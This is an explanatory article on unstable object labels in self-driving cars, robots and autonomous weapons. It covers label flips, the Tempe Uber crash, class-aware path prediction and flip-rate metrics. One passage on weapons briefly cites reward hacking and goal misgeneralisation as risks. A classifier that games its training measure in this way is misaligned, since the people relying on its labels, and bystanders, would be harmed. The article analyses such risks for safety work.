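# Volatile object classification in autonomous systems

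## What an object class is and how it can change

Driverless cars, delivery robots and weapons that pick their own targets sort the objects around them into categories and use those categories to decide how to act. Each category, such as pedestrian, vehicle or military target, is an object class. A system's class list is the full set of classes it can assign, and an object's label is the class the system currently assigns to it.

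Many of the label changes that occur while a system runs are correct, because the object has changed or the system has better information about it. Volatility means label changes that the object itself does not justify and that users cannot predict. The opposite failure is a stale label, which the system keeps after the object or the information about it has changed. Both failures matter because the system uses the label to help choose its next action. For example, a car that misclassifies a person as a traffic cone will predict that the person won't move.

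### From sensor to action

The chain from sensor to action is easiest to see in self-driving software, because some of its code is public. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) send data to a perception component, which passes its results to planning. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists detection, tracking and prediction as parts of perception.

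Classification generally happens in the first step, detection, which finds objects in a single set of readings and gives each one a position, a size and usually a class. Tracking then links detections over time into a track, a running record of one object's positions, speed and labels. Prediction extends the track forward, typically over several seconds according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Planning chooses a path that fits the forecast, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. A weapon's sequence is similar but ends in a strike. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes armed drones that identify a threat from sensor inputs, fix on it and strike once a threshold value has been reached.

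The class also affects steps that may seem independent of it, such as tracking. A tracker has to work out which new detections belong to which existing tracks, and Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* limits the possible matches by class. By default, it allows matches among cars, trucks, buses and trailers, and among motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, but not between the two groups. If an object's label changes from one group to the other, the system may start a new track that lacks the old one's history. To handle some label changes, the tracker runs a pedestrian motion model and a bicycle motion model side by side. It does the same for passenger cars and large vehicles, which the documentation describes as hard to tell apart and "not stable".

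Some newer designs have no such visible steps. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, contrasts modular systems like Autoware with end-to-end systems, which map raw sensor data directly to a plan and sometimes to the controls, so an engineer may find no object label to monitor. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that these systems do not remove structure, and describes learned internal representations coupled to the final driving behaviour. Such a representation can presumably still shift between "person" and "bicycle", though an investigator would have less to read afterwards.

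### Scores and labels

A classifier gives a score to every class on its list. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label is usually the class with the highest score. *ObjectClassification*, a message format for the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS), pairs one of twelve labels with a probability. Most of the labels name a kind of thing (car, bus, animal), but two describe whether a vehicle can drive over or under an object: "over-drivable", for something like a leaf, and "under-drivable", for something like an overpass. Assigning either of these two labels wrongly can lead almost directly to a wrong driving decision.

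Suppose a classifier gives an object a score of 0.48 for pedestrian and 0.46 for cyclist, with the remaining 0.06 spread over the other classes, so the label is "pedestrian". In the next camera frame, a shadow falls across the person's legs, and 0.011 moves from the pedestrian score to the cyclist score. The scores are now 0.469 and 0.471, and the label changes to "cyclist". If the scores had started at 0.90 and 0.05, the label would have changed only if more than 0.425 had moved.

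So an engineer can infer almost nothing about the size of the change in the evidence from the size of the label change. The margin between the two highest scores predicts a flip, and the top score alone doesn't give that margin. A label scored at 0.48 could easily flip if the runner-up is at 0.46, but is fairly safe if the runner-up is at 0.10. The effect of a flip also depends on what the next module receives. Autoware's *Perception* attaches a list of labels and probabilities to each object, so a planner could in principle detect that 0.48 and 0.46 had become 0.469 and 0.471 and carry on much as before. If the planner reads only the winning label, its input simply changes from a pedestrian to a cyclist. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that interfaces between modules commonly pass on only selected descriptors, such as position and velocity, and that existing modular systems have no practical way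 to stop errors building up from one stage to the next.

Uncertain measurements can produce close scores. Schäfer, Alrifaee and Hashemi (2025), in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure*, used a roadside sensor to classify road users by length and width alone. Their system stores an average size and a spread for each class. It scores each class with Bayes' theorem, multiplying how common the class is by how well the measured size fits it and scaling the result. The calculation adds the measurement's uncertainty to the spread of each class, so an uncertain measurement flattens the curve of likely sizes for every class and tends to bring the scores together.

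When a vehicle enters the sensor's view, only part of it is visible at first. Its estimated length grows as more appears, and its label can pass through several classes on the way. In 19 passes of a test car, 99.6% of the frames carried the label "car", and the exceptions occurred as the car entered the view. The system gave 47 of 48 tracks the right class for most of their duration. The one failure was a cyclist who rode straight at the lidar and whose footprint from that angle looked like a pedestrian's. The test was small and took place at one site in good summer weather, but it suggests that label errors cluster in particular situations, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

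### Four routes to a different label

The most direct way for an object's class to change is through new sensor readings. For example, a delivery robot detects a low dark shape on the pavement twenty metres ahead and labels it "bag". At eight metres, its camera resolves a tail, and the robot changes the label to "dog".

A label can also change because of information from outside the sensors, such as an intelligence record or a person's answer to a question. For example, a surveillance drone might label a lorry "military vehicle" and then receive a record that lists its number plate as a hospital's. The label would change to "protected vehicle", although the lorry looks the same. Civilian systems use outside information too. Autoware, for example, accepts traffic-signal states from external sources and merges them with the signals that its own cameras recognise. An outdated record or a mistaken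 person can make a label wrong, and testing the camera will not reveal either error.

The third route is a change to the model (the trained classifier). For example, a warehouse installs a new version on its robots. The old version always labelled a hand-pushed trolley "trolley", but the new one labels it "shelf", so the robots plan their paths as if the trolley could not move.

Finally, someone can change the class list. For example, a city's driverless buses might label people on electric scooters "pedestrian", the closest class available, until the operator adds a "scooter rider" class. In November 2021, a developer added a bus class to Autoware's *ObjectClassification.idl*, the file that defined an earlier version of its class list. Until then, that list had no label specifically for buses.

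Sensor readings and outside information usually change the label of one object at a time, while the system is running. A new model or class list can change the labels of many objects at once, even when the objects themselves haven't changed. To tell these causes apart later, investigators need a log that records not just the labels but also the scores, any outside messages, and the versions of the model and class list in use.

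### Which changes are right

Whether a label change is good or bad depends on what happened to the object. Take a cyclist whom the system has labelled correctly:

| | Label changed | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Object changed** | Correct revision: the rider gets off and walks, and "cyclist" becomes "pedestrian" | Stale label: the rider gets off and walks, and the label stays "cyclist" |
| **Object unchanged** | Volatility: the rider keeps riding, and the label switches between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" | Correct stability: the rider keeps riding, and the label stays "cyclist" |

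The top row has to be read broadly to include cases where only the knowledge of the object changed, as with the hospital lorry and the dog first taken for a bag. Both count as correct revisions, provided that the new information is good. The table also assumes that the label was correct at the start. Schäfer and colleagues' cyclist was labelled a "pedestrian" for most of the track. That label was an ordinary misclassification at first, and would count as stale only from the point where the readings were good enough to show the bicycle.

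Some label changes are correct revisions, so fewer changes are not always better. A system that freezes the first label it assigns to each object eliminates volatility, but it also leaves labels stale when they should have been revised.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign recogniser that locks a label once several frames agree on it with enough confidence, and then keeps it even if the classifier labels a later single frame differently. A wrong label would then last as long as the track, so the design lets another class replace it if the new evidence is stronger by a set margin. Replacing the label is easier when it is "unknown", because dropping an "unknown" is less dangerous than missing a real change of class.

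Small changes in how much weight a system gives past readings can affect its estimate of an object. Schäfer and colleagues' system multiplies its accumulated evidence about an object's size by a fixed factor before adding each new reading. With a factor of 0.92, the size estimate could grow and shrink at an adequate rate. From 0.95 upwards, it began to lock, which could leave a vehicle at the edge of the view with too small a size. This matters because the system uses size to determine an object's class. A factor of 0.92 gives past and present readings a combined weight of about 12 readings, or roughly 1.25 seconds at the sensor's ten readings a second, while a factor of 0.95 gives them a weight of about 20 readings, or 2 seconds.

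A running system can count its own label changes, which gives it only the columns of the table. It can't determine the row without an independent record of what the object was, usually made by people who review the recordings afterwards. A low count of label changes is therefore weak evidence of reliability, because it is equally consistent with labels that are correctly stable and labels that are stale.

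### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Critics of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, question the reliability of classification as part of a broader case against them. Defenders expect these weapons to be more precise than soldiers and free of fear and anger. Renic and Schwarz quote a US government commission's view that such weapons, "if properly designed, tested, and used", could improve compliance with the laws of war.

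Colijn and Podar (2024) address that promise in *The Technical Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a policy brief for the advocacy group Encode, and return to it in a February 2025 paper. They argue that a weapon can achieve the proposed advantages only if it turns what it senses into objects and classifies them. In their view, a range of systematic risks limits how reliable and predictable classifying algorithms can be, so the advantages are in doubt, and even a rigorously tested weapon may behave unpredictably and harmfully in real conditions.

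The first step seems right: a weapon can't spare civilians more reliably than a soldier does unless it can tell who they are. The second is more mixed. Colijn and Podar list the opacity of AI decisions among the systematic risks, and this is directly relevant to volatility because users who can't see why the system chose a label will struggle to foresee when the label will change. They also list reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training measure without doing the intended task, and goal misgeneralisation, where it pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings. Both are serious, but they mainly concern what a system has learned to pursue, and a weapon could have either problem even if its labels were perfectly stable.

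Other critics come closer to describing the mechanism. Renic and Schwarz, drawing on the military scholar Paddy Walker, stress that a weapon in a changing battle must keep recalculating the probabilities it uses to classify objects, so a decision to kill rests on an approximation. They add that frequent updates make the system harder to verify. Simmons-Edler and Lushenko (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point to poor reliability in unfamiliar environments.

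The main difficulty for the critics is that people misclassify too. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite the analyst Larry Lewis's finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. Showing that classifiers are unreliable therefore doesn't show that they are worse than people. But it does mean that anyone who claims a weapon does better has to measure its errors, including those from stale labels, in conditions like those of its use. No treaty on autonomous weapons requires this. The UN conference on the subject in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to US and Russian opposition. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but its legal status remains unsettled,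 according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

Civilian vehicles and robots use the same kind of scores and labels as weapons, so their labels can change in the same way. Unstable labels played a part in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a woman crossing the road. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) shows a classifier for animal footage that labelled one rabbit a swan and a cat, and labelled a single deer as a horse, roe deer, fallow deer and red deer in different frames. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) attributes part of the apparent label flicker in drone footage to camera movement.

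## Tracing which decisions depend on the class

The harm a label change can do depends on how the rest of the system uses the label. So the first job for anyone who builds or judges such a system is to list every component that uses the label and what each one does when the label changes.

Some of these components are easy to find because their settings are listed by class. Autoware's tracker has a separate maximum matching distance for each pair of classes, and by default it matches "unknown" tracks only to "unknown" detections. Other components depend on the label indirectly. A braking module might never read the label but still use a predicted path that depends on it. The label can also determine whether a component receives other information. Autoware's tracker estimates the velocity of unknown objects but by default doesn't pass it on. If the detector changes a walking person's label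 from "pedestrian" to "unknown", the planner may receive a new object with no velocity.

For a vehicle or a weapon, the list might start like this:

| Component | What it uses the label for | What a label change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Matching new detections to existing tracks | Start a new track with no history |
| Path prediction | Choosing a motion model and a likely goal | Make the forecast jump, or reset it to "static" |
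| Right-of-way rules | Giving way to pedestrians at a crossing | Make the car drive on, or wait for a lamp post |
| Speed and clearance limits | Slowing down and leaving more room near people | Lift the limit while the person is still there |
| Alarms | Alerting an operator to certain classes | Silence the alarm, or repeat it until the operator ignores it |
| Permission to move off | Holding the vehicle while someone is close | Release the vehicle too early |
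| Permission to use force | Allowing strikes on some classes and forbidding them on others | Turn a forbidden strike into a permitted one |

It helps to note beside each entry what information the component discards when the label changes and whether the action that follows is reversible. A car that slows for a lamp post can speed up again, but a strike is irreversible.

A lost track can have the same effect as a changed label. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Zoox's driverless taxis. When stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second, the taxis could in rare cases set off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside them. The entry for "permission to move off" should therefore also cover losing the label along with the track.

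An engineer reading the code can miss indirect uses of the label. One way to look for them is to replay a recording with one label altered and compare the outputs. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on HAICU, a path predictor that takes a probability for every class as input. When they set every road user in a scene to "pedestrian" with complete certainty, HAICU predicted that the cars would move at walking speed, while its forecast for the real pedestrian hardly changed.

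### The Tempe crash, second by second

The 2018 crash in Tempe shows what can happen when nobody has worked through the path prediction entry. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) under an experimental system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an Uber operator in the driver's seat to supervise. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, sets out what the system recorded.

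Uber's system could label an object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other", which meant unknown. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the label determined the object's assumed goal. For example, the system generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It predicted an object's possible paths from this goal and the object's earlier positions, but it stopped using the earlier positions whenever the label changed. The system gave no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

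| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected the woman for the first time and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | Lidar detected her, and the system treated her as a new object with no history or speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | The label changed, so the system had no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The label held, so the system could use some history |
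| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between static and the left lane | The system lost the history at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | The label changed again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The label held |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking began |
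| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

At 5.6 seconds the system had an estimate of the woman's speed, but it lost that estimate 0.4 seconds later. When a label lasted, the system took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to predict again that she was moving, but the next label change reset the prediction.

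A steadier label would not necessarily have saved her. If the label had stayed at "other", the system would have kept treating her as stationary. A constant "vehicle" or "bicycle" label would have preserved her earlier positions, but the system would still have assumed that her goal was to continue along the lane. A constant "pedestrian" label might have worked. The system did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from their observed velocity if it classified them as pedestrians throughout. A measure of how often the label changed, such as the flip rate, would therefore not have exposed the whole fault, because much of it lay in how the path predictor used each label.

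Suppressing braking was a separate design decision. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or to change its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact.

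A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that, within Uber's limits on braking, the car could still have stopped 2.5 seconds before impact but not 1.2 seconds before. At 2.5 seconds, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction then would have prevented the emergency, so neither the limits nor the one-second delay would have mattered. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. Braking at once within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the deceleration would still have been building up. The police put the car's full braking capacity on that road at 0.92 g, which could have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. By the time the suppression began, therefore, the limits on braking mattered more than the delay.

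### The other causes

Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. For the investigation, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The NTSB reports that the factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a straight walk at constant speed, so it is better evidence about the braking than about how reliably the system would have recognised her. But in a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, a real XC90 also either avoided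 a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber changed its path prediction to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It also removed the suppression, raised the limit on how fast the deceleration could change from 5 to 20 m/s³, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. By the same rough calculation, the new limit would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph even if the system had recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. When Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own test of several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

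The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, not classification. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, which led to this failure. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against their growing complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the drug-impaired pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

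In its findings, the NTSB faulted Uber for not managing the risk that its system would fail to classify a person crossing mid-block and predict their path. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. A dependency list would have shown that the path predictor could represent such a crossing only if the person was labeled "pedestrian" and kept that label.

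### Keeping motion separate from class

A hypothetical example shows why Uber's later change to its tracking history matters. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second is 80 metres, or 4 seconds, from the line where a person is crossing the road. The person starts 6 metres to the left of the centre of the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second. The system takes a reading every half second and changes the person's label each time.

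| Time | Label | Distance from the car's path | Predicted distance at 4 seconds, history discarded | Predicted distance at 4 seconds, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Vehicle | 6.00 m | 6.00 m | 6.00 m |
| 0.5 s | Other | 5.25 m | 5.25 m | 0.00 m |
| 1.0 s | Vehicle | 4.50 m | 4.50 m | 0.00 m |
| 1.5 s | Bicycle | 3.75 m | 3.75 m | 0.00 m |

A system that discards the history has only one position after each label change, so it can't calculate a velocity and predicts that the person will stay safely to one side. A system that keeps the history divides the 0.75 metres between the first two readings by half a second and gets 1.5 metres a second. At that speed, the person will cover 5.25 metres in the remaining 3.5 seconds and be directly in front of the car. This calculation doesn't use the label, and it predicts the collision while the car still has 70 metres to stop.

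Real position readings contain errors, which makes a long history more valuable. If each position could be wrong by 0.1 metres, two readings half a second apart could give a velocity that is wrong by 0.4 metres a second. The predicted position at 4 seconds could then be wrong by about 1.5 metres, which is enough to miss the collision. With readings 1.5 seconds apart, the error at 4 seconds shrinks to about 0.4 metres. So a label that changes every few readings can make the forecast inaccurate even if the system recovers some velocity between the changes.

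Velocity can't replace the class entirely, because the class helps to predict what an object might do next. A person waiting at the kerb and a parked trailer are both stationary, but only the person might step out. In Tempe, when the system had some history of the woman's movement, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, although she was walking across it. The NTSB doesn't say whether the history was too short or the assumed goal overruled it. A designer should therefore test that the system keeps an object's history when its label changes, and that enough sideways movement can override the goal that comes with the class.

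A predictor can keep motion separate from the class by using one motion model that suits every class, as HAICU does. It lets any object move in any direction, because the usual car model doesn't allow sideways movement and would be too restrictive for a pedestrian wrongly labelled "car". Ivanovic and colleagues compared HAICU with Trajectron++, an earlier predictor that has separate components for different classes. They also tested a reduced version of HAICU that received only the most likely class. On a set of recordings with many uncertain classes, the reduced version had an average position error of 0.69 metres over three seconds, against 0.75 for Trajectron++. On a second set with very few uncertain classes, the errors were 0.44 and 0.47 metres. These results suggest that sharing one model across classes helps even when the system commits to a single label.

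Autoware's parallel pedestrian and bicycle models are another solution, but they cover only the class changes that the designer foresaw. They would not help with a switch between "vehicle" and "other", the switch that the Tempe system made most often.

### Predicting over several classes

When an object's class is uncertain, the system can give the path predictor the probability of each class instead of only the most likely label. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), motion prediction typically uses only the most likely class, which can cause errors with pairs such as bicycles and motorcycles.

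Ivanovic and colleagues developed HAICU to fix this. In a large set of driving recordings from Lyft, they found that the most likely class changed for 2.1% of road users during observation. Many of the errors persisted, and a majority vote over half a second, a simple form of label smoothing, corrected only 1–3% of the cases. Using the full class probabilities brought almost no benefit on these recordings, though, because the classifier nearly always gave one class a score close to 1, even for objects whose label switched.

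So they assembled another set of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo, with less certain scores. Using the full probabilities on this set reduced the average forecast error over three seconds from 0.69 metres to 0.65. This modest gain depends on the classifier's scores matching how often it is right. HAICU's forecasts also changed smoothly as the probabilities changed, so a small shift between two close scores, like the one between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" described earlier, should no longer make the forecast jump.

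A more obvious method is to make one forecast for each class and mix them in proportion to the class probabilities. In the same comparison on the Tokyo scenes, this gave an error of 0.84 metres, worse than Trajectron++. Ivanovic and colleagues think the separate forecasts interfered with one another during training because all were trained to match the same path. The result is evidence against training the forecasts jointly in this way, but not against mixing in general.

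Better forecasts don't necessarily produce better driving. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) connected HAICU and Trajectron++ to the same planner and used each pairing to drive a simulated car. When planning 8 seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. It scored 0.72 with a predictor that ignored class and assumed everything keeps its current velocity.

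The simulated scenarios contained no class probabilities, so this result is weaker support for using them than it appears. HAICU was trained on the Tokyo recordings and then tested without its main advantage. Shah and colleagues attribute its success to calibration, meaning that its predicted uncertainty matched its actual errors more closely. Its lead over the constant-velocity predictor is only 0.07, and each score has a standard error of 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that forecasts with poorly calibrated uncertainty make a planner perform much worse, and that a forecast from motion alone is surprisingly competitive.

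Other researchers design planners that account for uncertainty about an object's class. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses robots that must keep a different distance from each class of object. The planner uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to calculate margins that hold with a chosen frequency. The user sets the share of missions the robot should complete successfully, and the planner doesn't require a model of the sensors' errors.

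Solving the planning problem exactly is harder. *Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a robot that is unsure what it is observing has to base its actions on its whole history of observations. Even simplified versions of the problem are PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, so practical planners have to approximate.

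### Unknown objects and independent checks

Every class list needs a default for objects that the system can't identify. Uber's system assumed that they would not move. A cautious default would be to treat them as solid objects that might move, and to give them plenty of room until the system has better information.

Treating unknown objects as obstacles by default makes trips slower. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a car on a route of about 110 metres with seven vehicles and four objects that its onboard classifier had never learned: two traffic cones, a barrier and a bin. The trip took 25.94 seconds when the car used this default and relied on its own computer, and 22.35 seconds when it could query a larger remote model. The larger model also suggested which lane to use, so the default accounts for only part of the 3.6-second difference. The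 default works only for objects that the system recognises as unknown. In a separate test on classes that were new to it, the onboard classifier detected and flagged only 61% of the unknown objects.

Chen and colleagues' method for deciding when to query a larger model is also useful for tracing dependencies. The system builds several plausible versions of the scene, plans a route through each, and estimates how much the plan would improve if the true version were known. If every version leads to much the same plan, the uncertainty doesn't matter at that moment. In the simulated trip, this method queried the larger model twice, compared with four times when querying at fixed intervals. An engineer could run the same comparison on recorded scenes to find where a label change would alter the car's path.

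The final safeguard is a collision check that doesn't use the class. It tests only whether a solid object is in the car's path, or will be if the object keeps moving as it is. Zoox has some kind of separate check. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), written by Zoox, describes an extra layer that tests the main system's planned path using "its own perception and algorithms" and can intervene. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a power to veto the planned path.

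However, a check can be independent of the main system and still depend on class. Zoox does not say whether its check ignores the class. Volvo's emergency braking was separate from Uber's software, but it too was designed to recognise particular things: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. Two classifiers are less likely to both fail than one is alone, but both could misclassify an unusual object, such as a person pushing a bicycle. A check without classes avoids that problem, but it will sometimes brake for a drifting plastic bag because it can't identify the bag as harmless.

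### When braking pays

Whether such braking is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that braking needlessly does 1 unit of harm, a collision does 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If the probability of a collision without braking is *p*, the expected harm is 1,000*p* from driving on and 1 − *p* from braking. Braking does less expected harm when *p* is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

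At that threshold, relying on the most probable label can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the system gives an object a probability of 0.97 of being a plastic bag and 0.03 of being a child. If it is a child, the chance of a collision without braking is 0.1. The overall probability of a collision is then 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, three times the threshold, so the car should brake, but a planner that receives only the label "bag" would drive on.

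By the same arithmetic, a small change in scores is harmless even if it flips the label. Take the object whose scores moved from 0.48 for pedestrian and 0.46 for cyclist to 0.469 and 0.471. Suppose that without braking, the chance of hitting it is 0.02 if it is a pedestrian and 0.03 if it is a cyclist, and ignore the remaining classes. The label changes from pedestrian to cyclist, but the probability of a collision rises only from 0.0234 to 0.0235, which is far too little to change the decision to brake.

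For a weapon, striking wrongly is usually a worse mistake than holding fire wrongly. If striking a civilian is counted as 1,000 times as bad as holding fire against a real target, a strike does less expected harm than holding fire only when the chance that the target is a civilian is below about 0.001. A score of 0.95 for "military vehicle" would fall far short. The rules on the use of force don't reduce to a single ratio, but the example shows why the components on the list can't all use one confidence threshold, since a score high enough to slow a car may be far too low to permit a strike.

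### The cost of false alarms

With a threshold of 0.001, a car would brake for many things that pose no danger. Even if the probabilities are correct, braking for events right at the threshold causes about 999 needless stops for every collision it prevents. Uber used its one-second suppression because of this concern. The company told the NTSB that false alarms would cause the car to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

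The concern was reasonable because hard braking can injure passengers and surprise the driver behind. If that raises the average harm of a needless stop from 1 unit to 5, the threshold rises to about 0.005. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed needless braking, so they don't show that false alarms caused the collisions.

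Badly calibrated probabilities make the problem much worse. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.001 to events that lead to a collision only once in 100,000 times. It will then make 100,000 stops, with a total loss of about 100,000 units, to prevent one collision with a loss of 1,000. Checking the calibration takes a lot of data. If 0.001 is right, an engineer needs about 10,000 such events to expect ten collisions, and will have to find most of them in simulation or infer them from near misses.

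A planner can also avoid some false alarms by braking gently at first. Suppose that easing off the accelerator carries a penalty of only 0.05 units and halves the chance of a collision. It is then worth doing whenever that chance is above 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold for hard braking. It also gives the sensors more time to gather evidence before the car has to brake hard. Uber's system also waited for better evidence, but at full speed and with only 1.2 seconds left.

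Shah and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off. When they halved the spread (the standard deviation) of the positions HAICU predicted, so that the planner treated the forecasts as more certain, the car's progress along its route rose from 0.60 to 0.70 of an expert driver's. But the average time to collision, a measure of the safety margin, fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. The overall score rose from 0.73 to 0.76, a difference within the range of chance. Whether the change counts as an improvement depends on how the scoring weights progress against safety.

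The suppression may not have been necessary, at least at low speed. When Uber removed it after the crash, along with making other changes, the company reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 45 mph, a car needs more than three times the distance to brake to a stop, so it has to react to objects further away, where sensors give less information about what they are.

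## Measuring label changes

Once a tester knows which components depend on a label, the next step is to measure how often labels change and how much the changes matter. The most common measure is the flip rate. *Beyond Benchmarks*, which tests the traffic-sign recogniser Edge-TSR, calculates it from a second measure, consistency:

consistency = consecutive pairs of observations with the same label ÷ (number of observations − 1)

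flip rate = 1 − consistency

The study calculates consistency for each track with at least five observations, then averages the results. Flip rate measures label changes in one system over time, whereas negative flips are identified by comparing two versions of a model.

### A ten-frame example

Suppose a woman cycles past a camera that takes ten frames a second. System A labels her "pedestrian" (P) or "cyclist" (C) in each frame:

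P C C P P C C C C C

Ten frames make nine consecutive pairs. The label changes in three of them (frames 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6), so the consistency is 6/9, or 67%, and the flip rate is 33%. Two of the three changes corrected a mistake, but the flip rate counts all three alike.

Three other systems label the same ten frames differently:

| System | Labels in frames 1 to 10 | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
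| A | P C C P P C C C C C | 33% | 70% |
| B | P P P P P P P P P P | 0% | 0% |
| C | P P P C C C C C C C | 11% | 70% |
| D | C C C C C C C P P P | 11% | 70% |

System B is wrong in every frame and still has a consistency of 100%. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns of this problem. A comparison of two reduced versions of Edge-TSR shows a milder case. The first version kept the first label it was confident about and had a flip rate of 1.24%. The second voted over recent labels without locking the result and had a flip rate of 2.23%. The first version was less accurate, at 62.64% against 65.17%, because it also locked in brief mistakes and blocked some correct changes.

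A tester should therefore always read the flip rate alongside accuracy. Even together, the two figures do not measure when mistakes occur. Systems C and D have identical scores, but C makes its mistakes when the cyclist first appears, while D makes them at the end, when she may be much closer.

Definitions also vary slightly. *A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (2026), which concerns fruit on a conveyor belt, divides the number of changes by the track length instead of the number of pairs. That would give system A a stability of 70% instead of 67%. The difference is negligible for long tracks.

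### Still images and video

Tests on unrelated still images can't reveal label changes, because each object appears only once. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of these changes. The researchers took one frame from each of several thousand videos, plus up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way). Four reviewers then removed neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different or had the wrong annotation, about 19% of the total. This left 3,139 groups of nearly identical images.

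Shankar and colleagues first scored 45 classifiers on the central frames alone, then counted a group as correct only if the classifier labelled every frame in it correctly. Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one of their two datasets and 10 on the other. They also tested one classifier without the reviewers' work. The review reduced its drop by less than 2 points, so visible changes in the scene explain little of the drop.

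This scoring is strict. A classifier that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will label all 21 frames in a group correctly only 81% of the time. Shankar and colleagues mention an earlier study that used a more lenient score and found a drop of only about 3%. Their own result is good evidence that labels can change when the picture hardly changes, but it doesn't mean that 16% of frames have the wrong label.

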